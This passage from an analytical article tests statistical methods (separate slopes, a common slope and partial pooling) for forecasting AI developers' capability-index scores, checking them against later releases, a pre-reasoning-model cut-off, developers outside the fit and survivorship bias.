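Later scores are a harder test of the common slope. Extended to 9 November, it gives Anthropic a forecast of 162.4, with an interval of 158.2 to 166.7. Bogaart and colleagues reported a score of 174 for Claude Fable 5.2, released that day, which is nearly 12 points above the forecast. Only three months earlier, Anthropic's score had fallen inside the interval from the same line. For OpenAI, the forecast for mid-November is 166.8, about 7 points below GPT-6.2 Astra's score. Google DeepMind's score did fall inside its interval. In Epoch AI's October newsletter, Mantell and Stewart (2026) gave Gemini 4 Argon 166, and the forecast was 163.5.

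All three errors have the same sign, but faster progress doesn't explain all of this, because the scale also changed. The September scores came from a version of the index that measured uncertainty by resampling benchmark results. *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model* (Barry, 2026) describes the switch to a Bayesian version, and *Epoch's newly Bayesian ECI is sensitive to how 100% scores are clipped* (Tim H, 2026) identifies one choice that affects its results. Claude Fable 5.1's published scores show the size of the changes, with 164 in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* (Lee) and 166 in the October newsletter. A shift of 2 or 3 points could account for Google DeepMind's error but not Anthropic's.

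### A cut-off before the reasoning models

The main trial covers a period when the frontier advanced at a steady pace. Forecasting from 31 August 2024 is a harder test, because that date falls just before the acceleration that Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* links to reasoning models. If a shared shock raised every developer's capabilities, the forecast errors should all have the same sign.

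The repeat uses the same design, with 13 months of records and a target date of 13 March 2025, 194 days after the cut-off. It has much less data. xAI drops out because the table has no score for it before December 2024. OpenAI and Anthropic have three records each, and Google DeepMind, DeepSeek and Alibaba have two each.

| Developer | Separate slopes | Common slope | Common slope without DeepSeek Coder | Outcome |
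|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 131.5 | 144.3 | 139.4 | 142.7 |
| Anthropic | 137.3 | 148.3 | 141.4 | 141.8 |
| Google DeepMind | 147.4 | 142.9 | 136.5 | 136.2 |
| DeepSeek | 172.7 | 132.2 | 136.4 | 139.7 |
| Alibaba | 139.1 | 141.4 | 134.5 | 133.4 |
| Average error | 13.1 | 6.0 | 1.7 | |

Under each of the three treatments, some forecasts were too high and others too low. With the common slope, four of the five were too high, although the acceleration at the frontier would suggest forecasts that were too low.

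Most of that overshoot comes from one data point. DeepSeek's first record in the period is DeepSeek Coder 33B, a programming model that scored 95.6 on an index of general capability. Six months later, DeepSeek-V2 scored 124.6. This apparent gain of 29 points raises the common slope from 13.9 to 20.1 points a year and makes every developer's forecast worse. It also inflates the estimated scatter, so the 80 percent intervals have half-widths of 13 to 15 points, compared with 5 to 6 when the programming model is left out. Both sets of intervals contain all five outcomes, but only the narrower set would have been useful. Morris warned of the same problem when a pitcher is added to the batting averages. There is a good reason to leave out a programming model, but nobody thought to check for one until the forecasts had gone wrong.

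Without DeepSeek Coder, the common slope works surprisingly well across a break where the frontier trend failed, because other developers were catching up with OpenAI. GPT-4 led the index for about a year after March 2023, according to Epoch AI, and OpenAI's own slope over the fitting period was only 3.8 points a year. Meanwhile, Google DeepMind rose from 116.9 to 127.2 and Alibaba from 112.6 to 125.3. Pooling raised OpenAI's estimated slope toward those of its followers, and reasoning models then happened to raise its scores at about that rate.

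That looks more like luck than foresight. Gains from copying a leader don't help predict whether the leader is about to find something new. If reasoning models had arrived a year later, the same common slope would have been far too high for OpenAI. But the case does show that a shock at the frontier need not produce errors in the same direction for every developer, because followers may be losing one source of gains just as they pick up another.

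### Meta and the other developers left out

The six developers are well known because they kept releasing competitive models, which makes the trial easier than real forecasting. Meta, the French company Mistral, and the Chinese companies Moonshot and Z.ai also have at least one record each in the main fitting period. Applying the slopes estimated from the original six developers to these four companies tests the method on developers that had no part in the fit.

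| Developer | Records | Common slope | Partial pooling | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | 2 | 149.6 ± 4.6 | 151.4 ± 10.8 | 155.2 |
| Mistral | 1 | 152.1 ± 4.9 | 153.6 ± 10.3 | 142.5 |
| Moonshot | 3 | 155.5 ± 3.7 | 156.4 ± 4.6 | 157.3 |
| Z.ai | 2 | 152.6 ± 3.9 | 153.1 ± 5.8 | 152.0 |

Meta's two records are Llama 4 Scout (130.5) and Llama 4 Maverick (133.0), which the table dates one day apart. A line through them rises by 917 points a year and gives a forecast of about 1,373. Any form of pooling fixes this, because two points a day apart contain almost no information about the slope.

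The table has no new Meta model for a year after Maverick. Then Muse Spark scored 152.6 in April 2026, 7.5 points above what the common slope implied for that date. A forecaster in January would have had no Meta score newer than Maverick's, which was nine months old and had been well behind the leaders. By August, Meta had reached 155.2, just above the top of the common-slope interval.

Partial pooling did better for Meta. It gives Meta a slope of 14.5 points a year with a wide range around it, because the statistical model assumes that developers' slopes differ and the data contain no information about Meta's own. The outcome falls well inside the resulting interval of 141 to 162. A common slope leaves out this uncertainty because it assumes that Meta's rate is the same as the other developers' and therefore just as well known.

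The forecasts for Mistral missed in the other direction. Its best score rose from 135.3 in May 2025 to only 142.5 in April 2026, and had not changed by August. The common-slope forecast was almost 10 points too high. The partial pooling forecast was even higher, although its interval missed the actual score by less than a point.

With these four added, the common-slope intervals contain eight of the ten outcomes and the partial pooling intervals contain six. Eight of ten matches the stated 80 percent, but both misses are developers whose progress differed from that of the others. None of the original six fell as far behind as Mistral or went a year without a scored release. So the trial selected developers partly on the outcome being forecast, which makes their rates look more alike than they are and makes the common slope look more accurate than it is.

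The selection looks worse over a longer period. Epoch AI's table names 16 companies and institutes that released a scored model in 2023, counting Google and Google DeepMind as one. Only seven of them have a scored model from 2026. The missing nine include Stability AI, 01.AI and the Technology Innovation Institute, which makes the Falcon models. Microsoft's latest entry is Phi-4, which scored 131.0 in December 2024. Extending that score at the common slope would give 153 by August 2026, but the table has no later Microsoft score to compare it with. Microsoft may have stopped competing on general capability, or Epoch AI may have had too few benchmark results to score Microsoft's later models.

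A forecast interval for an AI developer applies only if the developer keeps releasing models that someone tests. A complete forecast would also need a separate probability that this happens, which can't be estimated well from a table that includes only surviving developers. Demographers rarely face this problem because countries seldom disappear.

### Scores that changed after the cut-off

The trial's imagined forecaster also had information that was not available in January, because the 2025 scores come from the September 2026 table and reflect later benchmark results. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, which uses an earlier version of the index, puts Gemini 3 Pro at 153.99 instead of 153.06. Changing only that score raises Google DeepMind's separate-slope forecast by 1.7 points, nearly twice the size of the revision, because the last point in a short series strongly affects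 the fitted line. The common-slope forecast rises by only 0.6. Pooling therefore also reduces the effect of errors in individual scores, as long as the errors differ between developers.

Using the old score for one model is only a rough check, since the rest of the scale may have changed too. A proper repeat would need the whole index as it stood on 31 January 2026 and a version of the August scores linked to that scale. It would also need more cut-off dates, because the six August outcomes share one period, one index and many of the same technical advances, and the November scores show that a good result from a single date can quickly worsen.
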